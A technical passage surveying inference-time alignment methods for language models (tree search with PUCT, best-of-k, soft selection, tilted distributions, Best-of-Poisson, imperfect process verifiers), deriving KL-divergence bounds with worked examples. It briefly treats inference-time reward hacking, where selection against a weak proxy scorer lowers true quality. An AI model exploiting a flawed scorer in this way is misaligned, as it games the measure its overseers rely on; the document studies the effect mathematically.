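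Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short explanation. Ignoring the 1 in the denominator of the PUCT rule and writing n(a) as N × π(a), the score of a token becomes V(a) + λp(a)/π(a). The search always visits the token with the highest score, and each visit lowers that token's bonus, so the scores gradually converge. If they all equal some number α, then

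π(a) = λp(a) / (α − V(a))

where α takes the value that makes the shares sum to one. The optimisation problem has the same solution, because the derivative of its objective with respect to π(a) is V(a) + λp(a)/π(a), and at the maximum this must be equal for all tokens.

Suppose a rare token has base probability 0.01 and value 0.1, while a common token has base probability 0.99 and value 0. At λ = 0.1, the equation gives α = 0.11, so the rare token gets 0.001/0.01, or 10% of visits. At λ = 0.01, its share rises to 90%. With c = 1, these two settings of λ correspond to about 100 and 10,000 simulations.

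The calculation assumes that both values are known from the start, but the search can estimate the rare token's value only by visiting it. If both estimates start at the common token's value, the search first visits the rare token at about the hundredth simulation. The next fifteen or so simulations all go to the rare token, which brings its share of visits up to the level the formula predicts.

The approximation is also poor when there are many tokens and few simulations. Grill and colleagues prove that, for a fixed target distribution, each token's share of visits is within (A − 1)/(A + N) of the target, where A is the number of tokens and N is the number of simulations. They count one extra visit per token to avoid division by zero. With 100 simulations, the limit is 0.01 for two tokens, 0.33 for 50 tokens, and 0.998 for a vocabulary of 50,000, which guarantees almost nothing because two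 shares can never differ by more than 1.

In experiments on the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, using the exact solution instead of visit counts improved performance considerably at 5 simulations per move. From about 24 simulations, the two performed similarly. A language-model search that lists 50 tokens and runs 50 simulations has fewer simulations per action than Ms Pacman does at 24.

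### The direction of the penalty

The penalty is KL(p‖π), the reverse of the divergence KL(π‖p) that measures how far the search moves from the base model. A token the base model hardly ever picks has almost no weight in the penalty, so the search can amplify it without increasing the penalty much.

The table shows what happens to a rare token with a value advantage of 0.1 at different base probabilities. The last column replaces the penalty with λ × KL(π‖p), which changes the solution to the tilted distribution. This distribution multiplies each base probability by exp(V(a)/λ) and rescales the results.

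| Base probability | Surprisal (nats) | Share at λ = 0.1 | Share at λ = 0.01 | KL(π‖p) at λ = 0.01 (nats) | Share at λ = 0.01 with the opposite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 10% | 90% | 3.8 | 99.6% |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 1% | 90% | 8.0 | 69% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.1% | 90% | 12.1 | 2.2% |

At λ = 0.01, the token ends up with 90% of the visits, however rare it was in the base model. Whenever the value advantage d exceeds λ, the token's share of visits approaches 1 − λ/d as its base probability goes to zero. Therefore, λ and the values alone do not limit the divergence KL(π‖p), and the only general limit is the surprisal ceiling.

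The penalty limits how far the search can lower a token's probability. Grill and colleagues show that α is at most the highest value plus λ, so a token whose value is d below the best keeps at least λ/(λ + d) of its base probability. In the example at λ = 0.01, this lower bound is 9.1% for the common token, which keeps 10%. The bound preserves variety in the output, but it doesn't prevent the search from making a harmful rare token common.

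With the opposite penalty, no token can become more than exp(d/λ) times as probable, where d is now the difference between the highest and lowest values. In the table, that limit is about 22,000, which is too small to make a one-in-a-million token common. In an appendix, Grill and colleagues give a selection rule that matches this penalty. The rule replaces the PUCT bonus with (c/√N) × log[p(a)/(n(a) + 1)], which becomes very negative for improbable tokens.

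They also analyse a version of UCT, an older rule, that uses base probabilities. Its bonus contains the square root of p(a)/(1 + n(a)), and the corresponding penalty is 2 − 2Σ√(π(a)p(a)). This penalty never exceeds two, even if the search gives no probability to anything the base model would have written. With this penalty, the token with base probability 0.01 gets a share of 29% at λ = 0.1 and 99% at λ = 0.01, so the penalty doesn't limit amplification either.

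### From visit counts to an output

Sampling by visit counts and taking the most visited token can give very different divergences. In the two-token example with about 100 simulations, sampling returns the rare token 10% of the time, which gives a divergence of 0.14 nats. Taking the most visited token always returns the common one, which gives 0.01 nats. At about 380 simulations, the rare token becomes the most visited, and the divergence from taking the most visited token jumps from 0.01 to 4.6 nats. With sampling, the divergence rises smoothly and reaches 3.8 nats at 10,000 simulations.

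The temperature also matters. At τ = 0.5, the search squares the visit counts before sampling, which cuts a 10% share to 1.2%, close to the token's base probability, and raises a 90% share to 98.8%.

By the chain rule, the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences of the decisions at the root, averaged over the texts the search produces. Divergences at deeper nodes are left out because those nodes affect the output only through the values and visits they pass back to the root. Adding the penalties λ × KL(p‖π) along the response would give the wrong total, since each penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction.

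The 200-token response used earlier has 160 steps at which the scorer rates highest a token with 1% probability under the base model. Best of four adds 4.0 nats over those steps. If the top-rated token has a value advantage of 0.1 at each of them, sampling by visits adds about 23 nats with 100 simulations per token and 613 with 10,000. Taking the most visited token adds 1.6 nats with 100 simulations and 737 with 10,000. More simulations can thus greatly increase the divergence without changing the number of choices.

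Unlike with most searches, q(y) can be calculated exactly for PPO-MCTS. Each node has a fixed list of children, and the value network always returns the same number for the same text, so the search is deterministic until it samples from the visit counts. The normalised counts, after any temperature or cut-off, are therefore the exact probabilities of the next token under the search. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives q(y). The step-by-step estimator of Amini and colleagues also applies, and the search already computes all the quantities used in the estimator. If the search always takes the most visited token, the divergence is the surprisal of the response, as in classical beam search.

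### Why counting simulations isn't enough

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one has a base probability of one in a million. If both value estimates start at the common token's true value, the search first visits the rare token only after about a million simulations. In that case, the log of the number of simulations is at least as large as the divergence.

A different starting estimate changes this result. PPO-MCTS starts the estimate for each child at its parent's value. Suppose the parent's value is 0.1, the rare token is also worth 0.1, and the common token is worth zero. With c = 1, the search first tries the rare token after 98 visits to the common one, and the rare token becomes the most visited after about 400 simulations. If the search returns the most visited token, its divergence is then 13.8 nats, compared with 6.0 for log 400.

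Liu and colleagues chose this starting value because values in their models can be in the tens, and starting from zero suppressed exploration so strongly that the search behaved like greedy decoding. Two searches with the same number of simulations can therefore diverge from the base model by very different amounts.

Sampling the children prevents a rare token from becoming a candidate just because it is on a list. The log of the number of simulations can still be too low as a limit on the log density ratio, because each round of sampling builds on the branches that scored well, as in beam search. For example, a tree can use ten simulations to extend one promising branch ten times, sampling four children each time. The counting bound is then 10 × log 4, or 13.9 nats. Neither log 10, which is 2.3, nor the log of all 40 sampled children, which is 3.7, is a valid limit.

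Frankston and Howard describe a variant, RMCTS, for which the log of the number of simulations does bound the divergence of each decision. Before it knows any values, RMCTS divides the simulations among the possible actions in proportion to base probability, with random rounding. If there are N simulations, one goes to the root and an action with base probability p receives (N − 1)p on average. An action that receives none gets zero probability, so the search returns any given action with probability at most (N − 1)p. The divergence of the decision is then at most log(N − 1).

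With 400 simulations, RMCTS would thus return the one-in-a-million token at most 0.04% of the time. It uses the same optimal distribution as Grill and colleagues at every node, but only for actions that received simulations. Frankston and Howard allocate simulations in advance so that a processor can evaluate many positions at once. They report that RMCTS was often more than 40 times faster than ordinary tree search when searching from a single position. They tested it on Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, not on language models.

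### Listing tokens and sampling text

A token-level search can list all its options, but there are far too many possible sentences to list, so a sentence-level search has to sample them. If it samples K children per node from the base model, each level adds at most log K to the log density ratio, by the counting bound.

*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design between the two. It steers a large model with a pair of small ones, one trained on human preferences and the other not. The value of a partial response is the log ratio of its probabilities under the two small models. To expand a node, the search picks K tokens at random from the large model's most likely next tokens, and the large model continues each one to form a block.

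If the search picks five candidates uniformly at random from the 50 most likely tokens, each of those tokens has a 10% chance of being picked. A token with base probability 0.001 could then become up to 100 times as probable at that step, whereas sampling five candidates from the model would allow at most a factor of five. The paper's pseudocode, however, samples K blocks directly from the large model, so the counting bound would hold.

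The result about visit counts doesn't apply to W2S-AlignTree, which uses the counts to guide exploration but chooses the final response by comparing complete candidates under the two small models. It also gives each branch the value of its best descendant. In a sentiment task with Llama-3-8B, using the average of the children instead lowered the reward from 4.80 to 3.29. Taking the best value probably also increases divergence, because a single excellent continuation can determine the value of an otherwise mediocre branch.

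The selection rule differs from PUCT in two further ways. It uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a block, so a five-token block with probability 0.5 per token counts as 0.5, although its actual probability is about 0.03. It also increases the bonus for blocks after which the large model is uncertain. The rule therefore uses a reweighted version of the base probabilities even to guide exploration.

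Ding and colleagues start from the usual goal of maximising reward under a limit on the KL divergence, but their search doesn't enforce the limit. They compare methods by reward. They report enough settings for the sentiment task to calculate some of the bounds.

| Method, applied to Llama-3-8B | Reward | Bound on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2.25 | 0 |
| Best of 16 | 3.98 | 1.8 |
| Beam search, 4 survivors with 4 continuations each | 4.53 | 14.2 |
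| W2S-AlignTree, one token per step | 4.78 | 69 if it samples 4 children per node |

The beam search generates 50 tokens in blocks of five, so it has ten levels, as in the earlier worked example. Its bound assumes that the search starts with 16 candidates, and the bound for W2S-AlignTree assumes a number of children. Both bounds are on the divergence from the model at the paper's sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 with the 50 most likely tokens. The reward is a classifier's log-odds that a review is positive, so 3.98 corresponds to a probability of about 98% and 4.78 to about 99%. Most of the improvement came from best of 16, which has by far the lowest bound, although the true divergences of the other two methods may be well below their bounds.

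### Measurements and newer rules

Liu and colleagues compared PPO-MCTS with direct sampling from the same PPO model. In a task that required changing a text's sentiment, the search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative text. Using the value network to choose the best of 50 complete continuations gave little or no improvement, even though it could have moved the distribution by up to 2.9 nats.

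They also found that fluency and diversity stayed comparable. They measured fluency as perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, using a separate model, GPT-2 XL. The result shows that the text stayed about as probable under GPT-2 XL. The same calculation with the PPO model's own probabilities would have given the surprisal ceiling for the search.

The reward in PPO-MCTS includes a penalty, related to KL divergence, that compares the PPO model with the model before PPO training. For each token the search considers, the penalty is proportional to the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so it discourages tokens that PPO made more likely and encourages tokens that PPO made less likely. This may draw the output back towards the original model, but it doesn't measure how far the search moves the output from the PPO model.

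*Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021) describes an earlier translation system that uses a version of PUCT and applies a temperature to the base probabilities before the search starts. At a temperature of two, the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.91 and 0.09, so the rare token's bonus is nine times as large. The penalty then measures distance from this flattened distribution rather than from the base model.

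*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) replaces PUCT at the root with the Gumbel noise used in stochastic beam search. It uses the noise to sample candidate sentences without replacement, and Sequential Halving then repeatedly discards the weaker half. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) gives the rule for allocating simulations. With 16 candidates and 64 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, the surviving eight get two each, the next four get four each, and the last two get eight each.

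If the noise is added to the base model's own log-probabilities and no sentence is very probable, each decision can move the output at most about 2.8 nats from the base model, the same limit as for a stochastic beam of 16. The number of simulations doesn't change this limit, because deeper simulations only help compare the candidates already sampled. The method also guarantees that the expected value of the chosen action is at least the base model's average, but this guarantee applies to reward and doesn't limit distance.

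*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) makes the bonus larger for actions whose values vary between visits. Its rule, PUCT-V, corresponds to two penalties, both in the same direction as PUCT's. The first depends on the variance, and the second has a weight proportional to log N / (N + the number of actions), where N is the number of simulations. If an action's value never varies, only the second penalty remains. With two actions, 10,000 simulations and constants of one, its weight is 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for PUCT, so the search would abandon the base model's usual choices much sooner. Weichart developed PUCT-V for AlphaZero-type systems, not for language models.

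*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that visit counts are misleading in language because different branches can follow the same line of reasoning. It replaces them with learned counts that related branches share, which reduces redundant exploration. Grill and colleagues' solution assumes a separate count for each action, so it would need changes to describe this search, but the surprisal ceiling would still apply.

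## Soft selection

Best of k uses only the ranking of the candidates, not how far apart their scores are. Suppose a scorer gives two equally likely continuations 0.500 and 0.501. Best of four returns the second one 94% of the time, and the divergence is 0.459 nats, just as it would be if the scores were 0 and 1. Soft selection chooses at random, with probabilities that rise with the score. If each continuation is weighted by exp(5 × score), the second is chosen 50.1% of the time and the divergence is 0.000003 nats.

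An example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that ignoring the gaps between rewards can lower the average reward achieved at a given divergence. A model gives three answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best of four raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.239, with a divergence of 0.425 nats. Much of that divergence comes from the middle answer, which rises from 20% to 50% although its reward is only slightly higher than the worst answer's. The best possible distribution with the same divergence leaves the middle answer at 19% and raises the best one from 5% to 34%, for an average reward of 0.318.

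That optimum is a tilted distribution, here with weights of exp(λ × reward). A larger λ therefore means stronger selection, the opposite of its effect in the tree-search formulas, where λ was the penalty weight.

### Reweighting the next token

Besides blockwise search, Mudgal and colleagues tested a soft method that works on single tokens. After the text s, it samples the next token z from

q(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) × exp(λV(s, z))

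Here V(s, z) is the average reward for the response if the base model writes the rest. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this next-token distribution is the only one that maximises λ times the expected gain in V, minus the KL divergence from the base model.

The method scores every token in the vocabulary at each position instead of sampling candidates. As with PPO-MCTS, this gives the exact value of q(y), so anyone who runs it can measure the divergence by sampling responses.

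The range of the values also limits the divergence. Let K(λ) = log E_p[exp(λV)] at one step. Its first derivative is the average of V after reweighting, and its second derivative is the variance of V after reweighting. The divergence of the step is

λK′(λ) − K(λ)

This is zero at λ = 0 and increases at a rate of λK″(λ). If the values at this step span a range Δ, their variance is at most Δ²/4, and integrating from 0 to λ gives

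KL(q(· | s)‖p(· | s)) ≤ λ²Δ²/8

Halving the gap between the scores therefore divides the limit by four. In the two-token step with base probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, if the rare token's value is higher by 0.05 and λ = 5, the limit is 0.008 nats and the true divergence is 0.0004 nats. Best of four adds 0.025 nats at the same step, however small the gap.

Soft selection reduces divergence from the base model by making large changes only where they matter. The same change in probabilities still produces the same divergence. If there are only two tokens, for example, any method that raises the better one's probability from 50% to 94% has a divergence of 0.459 nats.

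The table compares best of four with reweighting at λ = 27 for a response with 200 choices, each between two equally likely tokens. The response's reward is the sum of the rewards of its choices. The better token is worth 0.1 more than the other in ten of the choices and 0.001 more in the remaining 190. Reweighting raises the better token's probability from 50% to 94% in each of the ten important choices.

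| Method | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four at every token | 0.521 | 91.9 |
| Reweighting with λ = 27 | 0.438 | 4.6 |

Reweighting achieves 84% of the gain with 5% of the divergence.

### The total over a long response

Multiplying λ²Δ²/8 by the number of tokens gives a bound that grows with length, like the additive bound. The true total need not grow, because each response receives only one reward. If the opening tokens already determine that reward, the candidates for each later token have nearly the same value, and reweighting barely changes their probabilities.

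The argument depends on V being the exact expected reward. In that case, averaging V over the base model's next tokens gives the value of the text so far, so each token changes V by an amount that averages zero. The variances of such changes add up to the variance of the final reward. When λ is small, each step's divergence is about λ²/2 times the variance of V at that step, and the sum is

KL(q‖p) ≈ (λ²/2) × Var_p(r)

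For a reward between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/4, so the approximate total is at most λ²/8 for responses of any length. It can be much smaller. If a response consists of 200 fair coin flips and the reward is the fraction of heads, λ = 5 gives a total of 0.016 nats and raises the average fraction of heads only from 0.500 to 0.506.

A slightly different argument works for every λ. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so log E_p[exp(λV)] is at least λ times the value of the text so far. The divergence of a step is therefore at most λ times the increase in average value that the reweighting causes there. Adding up these increases along the response leaves only the difference between the end and the beginning:

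KL(q‖p) ≤ λ × (E_q[r] − E_p[r])

If reweighting with λ = 5 raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.8, the divergence is at most 1 nat, regardless of the response's length.

A trained scorer only approximates V, and its errors can add divergence at every token. Mudgal and colleagues compare two training methods that are at least designed to estimate V. They prove that one of them, FUDGE, trained on the base model's own responses, converges under regularity conditions to a stationary point of the objective for the exact expected reward.

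### Tilting whole responses

Reweighting tokens by their expected reward doesn't generally produce the tilted distribution over whole responses. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. After A the reward is always 0.5, while after B it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both tokens have an expected reward of 0.5, so reweighting leaves the first choice unchanged. But B is the better first token if the search also reweights the second choice, because it can then favor the continuation with reward 1.

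The soft value takes this into account. For any partial response s, define

W(s) = log E_p[exp(λr) | s]

and let the next token have probability p(z | s) × exp(W(s, z) − W(s)). By the definition of W, these probabilities already sum to one. When they are multiplied along a response, each W(s) cancels against the one before it, which leaves

q(y) = p(y) × exp(λr(y)) / E_p[exp(λr)]

This is exactly the tilted distribution. Its divergence from the base model is

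KL(q‖p) = λE_q[r] − log E_p[exp(λr)]

The formula contains no sum over steps. If the rewards span a range R, the divergence is at most λ²R²/8 at any length, by the same argument as for a single token. With λ = 5 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 3.1 nats.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove a version of this construction for models whose next token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens and whose reward is a sum of local terms. They compute the soft values backwards from the end of the response. Far from the end, the reweighted next-token probabilities hardly change from one position to the next.

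In the A/B example, the two kinds of value give these results.

| Rule | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, λ = 5 | 0.747 | 0.326 |
| Soft value, λ = 5 | 0.924 | 0.849 |
| Soft value, λ = 2.5 | 0.777 | 0.326 |

With the same λ, the soft value moves the distribution further. With the same divergence, it earns more reward.

The soft value is hard to compute because it averages over every possible continuation. If the highest possible reward is known, rejection sampling avoids computing it by accepting each base-model response with probability exp(−λ × its shortfall from the highest reward). With λ = 5 and rewards between 0 and 1, this takes at most about 148 draws on average. The average number of draws can grow exponentially with λ.

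Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the tilted distribution uniquely maximises expected reward under a limit on the KL divergence. They also show that any method that stays within the limit and comes within ε of the maximum expected reward has a KL divergence of at most λε from the tilted distribution. At λ = 5, a method whose expected reward is 0.01 below the maximum is within 0.05 nats of the tilted distribution.

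Their main results concern a simplified model that chooses each token independently, with a total reward that is the sum of token rewards. The tilt then applies to each token separately, and for a fixed λ the total divergence is proportional to length. This is consistent with the earlier limits, because the range of a summed reward also grows with length. Whether a tilted distribution's divergence grows with length therefore depends on whether the range of the reward does.

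In the same simplified model, best of n over whole responses approaches the tilted distribution as responses get longer, provided n grows exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models with memory. They prove that the divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length, goes to zero, so the total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than the length.

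The two distributions can also coincide exactly for a single choice. The density of the winning point in best of k can be written as

k·v^(k−1) = k × exp((k − 1) × log v)

where v is the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. Best of k is therefore a tilt in which the log of this percentile takes the place of the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when no two outputs tie, best of k matches a tilt of the actual reward only if the rewards are distributed like the log of a percentile. For any other rewards, best of k spends divergence on differences in rank that are not differences in reward of the same size.

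### Soft best-of-k

When a step is a block or a sentence, there are too many possible continuations to reweight them all, so soft best-of-k draws k candidates from the base model and picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(β × its score). At β = 0, the choice is uniform and the output is an ordinary sample from the base model. As β increases, the method approaches best of k. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that adding Gumbel noise divided by β to each score and taking the maximum selects candidates with the same probabilities.

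A candidate y wins against the other k − 1 with the highest probability when all of them have the lowest possible score. If scores span a range Δ, each rival then has exp(−βΔ) times the weight of y. There are k places in which y can appear, so

q(y)/p(y) ≤ k / (1 + (k − 1) × exp(−βΔ))

The right-hand side is at most k and at most exp(βΔ), so the logarithm of the density ratio is at most the smaller of log k and βΔ.

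Aminian and colleagues present the logarithm of this expression as a bound on the KL divergence. Their proof limits the ratio for each response separately, so the bound is also a worst-case guarantee. They note that for very large β it becomes log k, which is looser than S(k).

Comparing soft selection with a uniform choice among the same k candidates gives a much smaller limit on the KL divergence. The uniform choice returns a sample from the base model. Given the candidates, the soft selection probabilities are a tilt of the uniform ones, so the divergence between them is at most β²Δ²/8. Ignoring which candidates were available cannot increase the divergence, so the same limit applies to the output's divergence from the base model.

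Suppose a search makes 200 choices, each among 16 candidates, with β = 5 and scores that differ by at most 0.05 at every step. The density ratio of each step is at most 16/12.68, or 1.26.

| Limit over 200 steps (nats) | Best of 16 | Soft best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the largest density ratio | 555 | 46 |
| KL divergence | 367 | 1.6 |

The worst-case figure of 46 nats is far below the additive bound of 367, and the limit on the average is lower still. Both are low because selection is weak, with no continuation becoming more than 26% more probable at any step.

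The range Δ has to cover every score the base model's continuations could receive, not only those in the sample. If a scorer uses the full range from 0 to 1 and β = 5, then β²Δ²/8 is 3.1 nats, more than S(16). But S(k) also limits any rule that returns one of k independent candidates, including soft selection, so the smaller of the two limits always applies. For 16 candidates, β²Δ²/8 is the smaller limit when βΔ is below about 3.8.

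The comparison with a uniform choice also gives a bound that needs no value for Δ. Let H be the entropy of the selection probabilities at a step. Their divergence from a uniform choice is log k − H, so

KL(q‖p) ≤ E_q Σₜ (log k − Hₜ)

The search already computes the selection probabilities, so it can record this number at every step without looking up base probabilities. Four candidates with scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 add 0.004 nats at β = 5. Four copies of the same token add nothing, because their scores are equal. A step therefore adds little to the bound when its candidates have similar scores or when the next token is predictable.

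It also applies to ordinary best of k if the search breaks ties at random. Each step then contributes log k minus the log of the number of candidates tied for first place. For the two-token step with four candidates and the rare token preferred, this contribution averages 0.054 nats, compared with 0.064 from the repeated-candidate bound and a true divergence of 0.025. At open steps, where ties are rare, the contribution is close to log k, and S(k) is the better limit.

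### How quickly it approaches the tilted distribution

With unlimited candidates, soft best-of-k produces the tilted distribution with λ = β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(tilted‖soft best-of-k) ≤ log(1 + CV²/k)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of exp(β × score) divided by its mean under the base model. For scores between 0 and 1, this is at most sinh²(β/2)/k. Bringing the limit down to 0.1 nats takes three candidates at β = 1 and 366 at β = 5.

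This theorem bounds the distance to the tilted target, not the distance to the base model. These distances can move in opposite directions, for example when two answers are equally likely and the better one has three times the selection weight of the other.

| Candidates k | Probability of the better answer | KL from the base model (nats) | KL(tilted‖soft best-of-k) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
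| 4 | 0.694 | 0.077 | 0.0077 |
| 8 | 0.724 | 0.104 | 0.0017 |
| No limit | 0.750 | 0.131 | 0 |

As k grows, the output gets closer to the target and further from the base model. A small value of the bound therefore shows that soft best-of-k is close to the best trade-off for its β, but it does not measure how far that target is from the base model. Adding the tilted distribution's divergence from the base model to the bound would not give a valid bound on the output's divergence from the base model, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

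*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also claims that the 1/k rate cannot be improved in general and supports this with a two-outcome example. The table doesn't fit that claim, because each doubling of k reduces the last column by a factor of about 4.5, which is closer to 1/k². The theorem's upper bound is valid but much too high for two outcomes. At eight candidates, the bound is 0.031 nats and the true value is 0.0017.

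Longer blocks need far more candidates. Suppose the tokens are independent and the reward is additive, and let ρ be 1 + CV² for a single token. Applying the theorem to a block of m tokens then replaces CV² with ρ^m − 1. (The paper's blockwise theorem has (ρ − 1)^m, which appears to be a misprint.) In the example above, ρ is 1.25. Three candidates are enough to bring the limit below 0.1 nats for one token, but a block of 16 tokens needs about 330 and a block of 64 needs about 15 million.

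Best of k has the same difficulty when it chooses among whole sequences, because the average reward over a long sequence is rarely far from its expected value. With 200 fair coin flips, best of four at every flip gives 94% heads. Matching that by choosing among complete sequences would take more than 10⁴⁰ of them. Short steps have this advantage only if the reward is a sum of parts that a scorer can judge separately, and the scorer has to run at every step.

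### A random number of candidates

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ, instead of two. The method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best of k with that many candidates, so it uses 1 + μ candidates on average.

When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density ratio of an output with score x is

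(1 + μx) × exp(μ(x − 1))

It is highest at x = 1, where it equals 1 + μ. This upper bound holds for any scorer, because best of k makes an output at most k times as probable and k averages 1 + μ.

Khalaf and colleagues derive the exact KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson for evenly spread scores and compare it with that of the tilted distribution with the same average score. The two divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats, a figure they found by evaluating the formulas numerically, not by measuring a language model. At μ = 3, Best-of-Poisson has an average score of 0.772 and a divergence of 0.4946 nats, compared with 0.4939 for the tilted distribution. Extending the best-of-k formulas to fractional k gives 0.516 nats at the same score, so ordinary best of k was already close to the optimum.

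The main practical benefit is finer control. With a fixed number of candidates, the smallest step up from no search is best of two, which has a divergence bound of 0.193 nats. Best-of-Poisson with μ = 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.0016 nats.

The near-optimality result assumes evenly spread scores. Converting scores to percentiles always satisfies this assumption, but the result then applies to the percentiles and not to the original scores. Best-of-Poisson still takes the maximum within each draw, so it treats a score difference of 0.001 the same as a difference of 1. If a search uses μ = 3 at each of 200 open steps, the divergence is about 99 nats, even if all the candidates are almost equally good.

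### Regret when the scorer makes mistakes

Soft selection may also help when the score is only a proxy for true quality. Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-k, measured in true reward:

regret ≤ √ε_β × (√C₁ + √C₂) + 2R × √(½ log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/k)) + (log C₂)/β

R is the highest possible reward. C₁ is the reciprocal of the base model's probability of giving one of the responses the scorer rates highest, and C₂ is the same quantity for the responses that are truly best. ε_β measures the scorer's error as an average of its squared errors over the base model's responses, with more weight on large errors as β increases. At β = 0 it is the ordinary mean squared error, and for very large β it approaches the largest squared error on any response.

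For ordinary best of k, the last term disappears, but the first term depends on the scorer's largest error. Suppose C₁ and C₂ are both 10, the scorer's typical error is 0.02 and its largest is 0.1. With enough candidates to make the middle term negligible, the bound is 0.63 for best of k and about 0.36 for soft selection with β = 10. If the scorer made no errors, the bound for best of k would be smaller, because the bound for soft selection would still include the last term.

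These figures are for short answers. If the best response has a surprisal of 30 nats, √C₂ and the matching factor in the regret bound for beam search are both about 3.3 million. Even the last term then exceeds the highest possible reward of 1 unless β is above 30. For long responses, both bounds are therefore usually too large to show which method is better.

Aminian and colleagues also tested the methods on OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, using prompts from a safety dataset and another language model's judgement as the true reward. When a weak reward model chose among the responses, quality fell as the number of candidates became large, but soft selection reduced the decline.

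## Inaccurate step scores and resampling

The length-independent limits for soft selection require exact step scores. Exact soft values cancel along a response because each text's value matches the average over its continuations. A trained scorer's estimates rarely match this way, and the mismatch can add to the divergence at every token.

Let Ŵ(s) be the estimated soft value of a text s, and let M(s) be the average of exp(Ŵ(s, z)) over the base model's next tokens z. Reweighting each token by the estimate gives a response of T tokens the density ratio

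q(y)/p(y) = exp(Ŵ(y))/M(s₀) × exp(Ŵ(s₁))/M(s₁) × … × exp(Ŵ(s_{T−1}))/M(s_{T−1})

where sₜ is the text after t tokens. With exact values, every factor after the first equals one, which leaves the tilted distribution. With estimates, the other T − 1 factors remain, and the KL divergence includes the average logarithm of each.

### A small error at every token

Suppose a response's reward depends only on its first sentence. Exact soft values then leave the probabilities of later tokens unchanged. Suppose also that the base model chooses A or B with equal probability for each later token, and that the scorer overrates any text whose latest token is A by 0.05. With λ = 5, the weight of A rises by a factor of exp(0.25), or 1.284. Its probability becomes 0.562, and each later token adds 0.0078 nats to the KL divergence from the base model.

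| Error in the score | Added per token (nats) | After 200 tokens (nats) | After 2,000 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.0078 | 1.55 | 15.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.111 | 22.2 | 222 |

For rewards between 0 and 1, exact soft values with λ = 5 keep the total divergence from the base model below 3.1 nats at any output length. Errors of 0.05 in the step scores add more than that on their own after about 400 tokens.

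The total grows because the error disappears and returns. If the scorer overrated responses with A in one position, and kept doing so until the end, its scores would be exact values for a slightly wrong reward. Only the token in that position would change, and the total would be 0.0078 nats.

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study how far such errors move the output from q*, the tilted distribution that exact values would produce. They prove that if the estimate of exp(W(s)) is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth for every partial response, then KL(q‖q*) is at most 2H × log(1 + ε) for a response of H tokens. If the estimates are also consistent, meaning that each equals the average over its continuations, the error no longer grows with H.

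The range bound for soft selection gives a smaller limit when ε is small. At each step, the output distribution is the target tilted by the scorer's error, whose logarithm spans at most 2 log(1 + ε). Each step therefore adds at most ½[log(1 + ε)]² to the divergence from the target. With ε = 0.1 and 200 tokens, the total is at most 0.91 nats, compared with 38 from the original bound. Both limits grow in proportion to length.

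One of their examples has three equally likely tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a target that excludes every response containing *c*. The scorer overrates texts ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the search produces *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 tokens, *a* appears about 5,238 times instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations more, and the output is 11 nats from the target. Its distance from the base model hardly changes, because avoiding *c* already contributes 0.405 nats per token and the error adds only 0.001.

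An inaccurate score can also leave the output too close to the base model. In another example, the tokens are 0 and 1, the base model chooses them with equal probability, and the target writes 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives correct scores, but one token late, so both possible next tokens get the same score. The search therefore reproduces the base model exactly, and after 200 tokens its output is 24 nats from the target.

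For some targets, no fast scorer can be accurate. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) cite the example of a number followed by its prime factors in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. An efficient program that sees only the text so far can't write such strings from left to right unless factoring is easy. Checking a finished string is fast, but exact soft values for its beginning would let a search factor the number.

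### A sampler that can erase tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a sampler that treats generation as a random walk on a tree of partial responses. At each step, it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it adds a token z with probability proportional to p(z | s) × V̂(s, z), or removes the last token with probability proportional to V̂(s), where V̂ is the estimate of exp(W).

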